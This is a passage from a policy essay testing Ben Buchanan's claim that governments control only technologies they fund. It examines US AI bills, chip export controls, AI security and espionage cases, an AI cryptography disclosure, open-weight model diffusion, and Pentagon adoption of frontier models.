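The main objection to Buchanan's conclusion is that governments control many technologies they neither invented nor funded. Drug companies pay for most late-stage trials of new medicines in America, but they cannot sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has examined the results. The agency employs scientists who can judge the trials, sees data that competitors do not, and sets conditions on what a company may claim. The law therefore gives it the advantages that a funder would have.

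Congress is considering something similar for AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the mildest of the three on standards. In its revised form it sets no binding federal safety standards.
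- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

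The SAFE AI Act would give officials a closer view of AI development than many funders get, without the government having to pay for any training runs. The officials would work inside the company as evaluators, whereas a research agency usually reads its grantees' reports and visits occasionally.

None of these proposals is law, though, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Companies release new frontier models every few months, so the regulator would first have to catch up. It would also have to hire the kind of specialists who have been leaving government. California has moved faster than Congress, passing a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

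The objection refutes the strong version of step 4, which says a government that did not fund AI cannot control it. It is much weaker against the version that says such a government does not control AI by default. Nearly two years after Trump revoked the reporting duty, Congress was still debating what should replace it. A government that had paid for frontier models would have had test results all along, without needing a majority in both houses.

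### The forecast of a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private leadership would not last. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a national project to build superhuman AI, because he thought no start-up could protect the technology from foreign spies or be trusted with so much military power. He did not think this required nationalising the companies, whose relationship with the government might instead resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon.

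If Aschenbrenner is right that the government will take over AI development, Buchanan has described a temporary condition. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not arrived, but private companies were still building and releasing the leading models in late 2026. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a step towards the compulsion that a takeover would require, but he did not carry out the threat. He instead pushed Anthropic away from the government, which is roughly the opposite of absorbing it. The military's move to several competing suppliers looks more like ordinary procurement than a national project.

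### The grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins think the government can no longer leave AI companies alone, but they reject the kind of strict state control applied to nuclear weapons. Under their proposed "grand bargain", the government would help the companies with energy, foreign talent and security, and in return the companies would help the government understand, test and use AI.

Energy is the most concrete problem. Buchanan and Collins cite an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They want AI companies to pay for this power and the government to speed up permits and grid connections. They fear that if the power is not available in the United States, companies will build data centres in the Gulf states, where a displeased government could switch them off.

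They cite a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, in which 70% of the top AI researchers based in the US were born abroad. They criticise the Trump administration for making visas harder to get, including by charging a $100,000 fee on applications for the main skilled-worker visa. The security help would include intelligence about foreign hacking and support in vetting staff.

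In effect, Buchanan and Collins want the government to gain influence by offering companies permits, visas and protection instead of research money. This could work because companies cannot easily get these things elsewhere, but it is a looser arrangement than a research contract. Giving a company a faster grid connection does not entitle officials to see its test results unless that is a written condition. Buchanan and Collins propose few binding conditions and expect "constant renegotiation". They also write that the 2024 memorandum's safeguards against surveillance and other abuses were essential to winning the companies' trust. Within four months of their essay's publication, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over surveillance.

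Their model is the American railways of the nineteenth century, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government supplied permits and safety rules. Buchanan argued on The Ezra Klein Show that safety rules can speed a technology up. He said that frequent crashes had put people off trains, and that signalling, air brakes and standard track widths made the railways safer and helped them grow.

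The history of railway brakes supports Buchanan, since it shows that a government can impose sensible rules on a private technology, but Congress was very slow to do so. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, and Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, more than sixty years after American railways began to open. Throughout that time, railway workers lost fingers and were killed using the old couplers. The companies also did much of the work of standardizing track widths themselves, and most southern lines converted within a few days in 1886.

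Some critics think the government is already too close to the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI companies use the race with China to win public support and resist regulation. Klein asked Buchanan about a related argument from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Khan thought the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that appeared to have trained a strong model cheaply, undermined the case for relying on a few giant companies. Buchanan replied that the most advanced models would still need enormous computing power, even as older capabilities became cheaper.

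In his conversation with Roberts, Ball worried about trust abroad. Some Chinese technology companies lose foreign customers who see them as assets of the Chinese military, and American companies have benefited from not having that reputation. Buchanan and Collins see China's fusion of its AI industry with its security services as an advantage that America needs to answer. They want safeguards, but the closer American companies get to the Pentagon, the harder it will be for them to persuade foreign customers that they are independent.

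Outsiders may also struggle to see what the government and AI companies have agreed. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which described an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

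## What private leadership does to secrecy and to the spread of AI

A government that wants to control a powerful technology has to keep the technology's secrets from rivals and make sure its own officials learn them. In a state-run project, the same arrangements do both. The Army ran the Manhattan Project's laboratories, so it guarded them and received their reports. A private AI company may do one without the other. It could guard its models well but tell officials nothing, or brief officials fully but still have its models stolen.

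### Who guards the secrets

American law treats nuclear weapons differently from almost any other technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nearly all information about designing the weapons or making their fissile material is secret from the moment someone produces it until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies no matter who paid for the work. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified a laser method of enriching uranium developed by Silex, a private Australian company.

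The law on nuclear secrets is weaker than it sounds. In 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

No such law covers AI, so developers decide what to publish. Trade secret law helps a company pursue a thief, but it does not require the company to keep anything secret. Google published the transformer design in 2017, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or training method. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models.

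Buchanan and Collins think private leadership leaves AI exposed to espionage. They expect Chinese spies to concentrate on model weights, because stealing them would save a Chinese company the cost of training. They also worry about theft of the algorithmic tricks that let developers get more out of each chip, since China is short of chips. They write that companies probably protect these tricks much less well than the government protected its main nuclear and space secrets, because officials have had little part in developing AI.

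Their example of a theft is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. They write that the Justice Department indicted him in March 2024 for "allegedly passing Google's AI chip designs to China". The courts have since found less than that. According to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

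A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network while he was appealing against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

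The case is poor evidence of Chinese state spying but fairly good evidence of weak security. Ding was a disorganised thief, yet he spent almost a year copying files from Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies, and prosecutors say Google found out only in December 2023. But he took files about chips and the software that runs them, not the weights of a frontier model, which a company might guard more closely.

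Other evidence suggests that AI companies are vulnerable. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies would need years of work, and probably government help, to withstand attacks by the most capable states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop such states.

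A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries so they could train their own models on the answers. Any company that sells the public access to its model will find this hard to prevent.

The government's atomic bomb project leaked secrets too. The Army fenced off Los Alamos, censored the mail and told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on secrets as well. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought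 1953 was the most likely date. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet program a year or two.

Buchanan and Collins could answer that government protection only has to be better than a company's, and it probably is. But nobody can measure the difference well, because the most successful thefts go undiscovered. A thief could also use a stolen model sooner than the Soviet Union could use Fuchs's description. The Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium, which took four years, while someone with enough chips could start using stolen model weights within days. AI companies may therefore need better security than Los Alamos had.

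### The cryptography disclosure

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI knew of weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, information the US government badly wanted to control. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

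The public first learned from the government, on 2 December, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA, the country's code-breaking agency, made the announcement with two other government offices. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort to calm people down after a week of mixed messages. That day Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminded the companies of the voluntary accord they had signed at the White House in September. President Trump had called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top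 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The government also influenced the research itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography work at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case".

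The government had not paid for these discoveries, but it was soon helping to decide who could know about them and whether the research continued. That is far more control than Buchanan's argument suggests it would have. The evidence better supports his point about knowledge, because officials say they learned of the discoveries from the companies.

The NSA may have known already. The security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. Government cryptographers have been ahead before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published it, and kept it secret until 1997.

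Soghoian's main complaint is that the people who run the internet's security do not know what to fix. NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. This secrecy has kept the details from many defenders as well as from rivals. One well-known engineer had to infer from the wording of the NSA's guidance that the problem might affect a widely used family of codes.

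The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the sources in Geo News, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough, since the 90-day estimates cover models in general and the companies kept developing theirs. But Soghoian told the reporters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Another source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The NSA would then be treating cryptography much as the 1946 law treats bomb designs, except that other countries already have capable AI models.

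### How AI spreads

The US government could decide how accurate GPS was for the rest of the world. Until May 2000, the Defense Department added deliberate errors to the civilian signal, which could put a receiver's position off by up to 100 metres. President Clinton then ended the practice, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight.

Even this control was incomplete. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had too few military receivers, so many soldiers used civilian ones and the department switched the errors off. Later in the decade another part of the government, the Coast Guard, broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships near American shores.

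AI companies sell to customers around the world and set most of the limits on those sales themselves. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its service in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. The government can pressure these companies, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

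Open-weight models are only months behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed them by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open-weight models are further behind the true frontier than Raschka's figures suggest.

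These leads are very short compared with those in earlier technologies. China completed its own worldwide satellite navigation system in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational, although Russia had a rival system almost from the start.

### Export controls on chips

The government has more power over chips than over models. Advanced AI chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, and those companies depend on American software and machinery. The United States therefore claims authority over chips made abroad with its technology, including those that Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The government has repeatedly changed its rules on these chips.

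| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Covered the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | Restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", which set limits for most of the world |
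| April–July 2025 | Stopped sales to China of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply, then decided to allow them |
| May 2025 | Announced the withdrawal of the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences to sell China the much stronger H200 |

The diffusion rule was the Biden administration's most ambitious attempt to decide where AI would spread. It let 18 close allies buy chips with few restrictions, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on sales to China and Russia. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of open-weight models. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it too complicated and bad for American innovation. Under a January 2026 rule, Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200 chips as it sells in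 the United States, and the U.S. government takes 25% of the proceeds.

The case for export controls on chips assumes that better AI models need more computing power, so a country that cannot buy or make enough chips will fall behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that it had never lacked money. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls would make sense even if AI never became very powerful, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons design and code-breaking. He would have restricted memory earlier and perhaps imposed a blanket ban on chipmaking equipment.

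Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had cost American companies a huge market and given Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. Smuggling is another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The width of that range shows how little of the smuggling the government can see. Buchanan considers weak enforcement the best argument against the policy and admits that the Commerce Department's export control bureau is "chronically underfunded", but he still thinks the government could enforce the controls.

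After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are about three months behind. The small gap does not necessarily mean the controls have failed, because without them there might be no gap at all, and a country needs chips to run models for millions of users as well as to train them. The controls have probably slowed China somewhat, but they have not stopped it from following closely. Buchanan, who said that a country that builds a lead and wastes it gets "zero points", claims only that the controls buy time.

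Export controls on chips do little to support Buchanan's general argument. The government bought most of the early integrated circuits sixty years ago, but its power over today's chips comes from export law and the industry's dependence on American suppliers.

### The three competitions with China

Buchanan described three competitions to ChinaTalk. Chips help most with the first, which is to make the best models, and American companies lead it by a few months. The second is for the world market, including developing countries. China's position is stronger there because anyone can download its open-weight models and run them without depending on a foreign supplier. The diffusion rule shows how these two competitions can conflict. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in 2025 that the rule's caps would drive other countries to buy from China.

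The third competition, to use AI for national security, worries Buchanan most. He compares AI to the tank. As he tells it, Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War without really knowing what to do with it. It then sat idle until the Germans worked out how to use it and rolled across Europe.

Britain used more than 400 tanks at Cambrai in 1917, and tanks helped the Allies win in 1918. In 1927 the British army set up an experimental mechanised force, which German officers studied closely. By May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. But the Germans had put radios in most of their tanks and grouped them in large divisions with close air support. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argued that even this way of fighting was not a settled doctrine, and that the victory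 in France owed much to improvisation and French mistakes.

Buchanan is right that the inventors of a weapon can lose to an enemy who organises better around it. But the tank is an awkward example for him, because the state led its development. The British Admiralty set up a committee in 1915 to develop it, and the government paid. Britain and France still didn't have the advantage in 1940, which suggests that paying for a technology doesn't reliably teach a government how to use it.

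Buchanan also wants an AI equivalent of Admiral Rickover. Rickover began studying reactors in 1946, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could approve at the commission what he had requested as a naval officer. He interviewed officers for the Navy's nuclear programme himself and ran it until 1982.

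An official who played Rickover's role for AI would have a different job. Rickover had contractors build what he specified, but an official bringing frontier models into the military has to adapt products that companies design mainly for other customers, on terms the companies may dispute, as Anthropic did. Rickover also spent nine years getting one submarine to sea, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within months.

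Buchanan therefore judges adoption by how soon the military and intelligence agencies can use a model after a company releases it, including on classified networks, and by how far they redesign their work around it. The Pentagon has improved a great deal on the first measure. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. The department had opened its internal AI service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 and reported 1.1 million users two months later.

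The military has also used frontier models in operations. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Maven, a system that helps analysts find targets in satellite and drone images, had more than 20,000 users by 2025.

There is much less evidence that agencies have redesigned their work. A user count includes people who tried a chatbot once, and an office can give everyone access to AI without changing how its staff work. Expertise is also a weak point. Buchanan said the firing of Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, worried him, and he called Nguyen one of the best civil servants he had worked with.

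Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many defence and intelligence officials respond to calls to adopt AI by saying they have used it for a long time and funded much of the research in the 1980s. He thinks they are missing how much the technology has changed. If he is right, having funded earlier AI has made some officials slower to understand the new kind.
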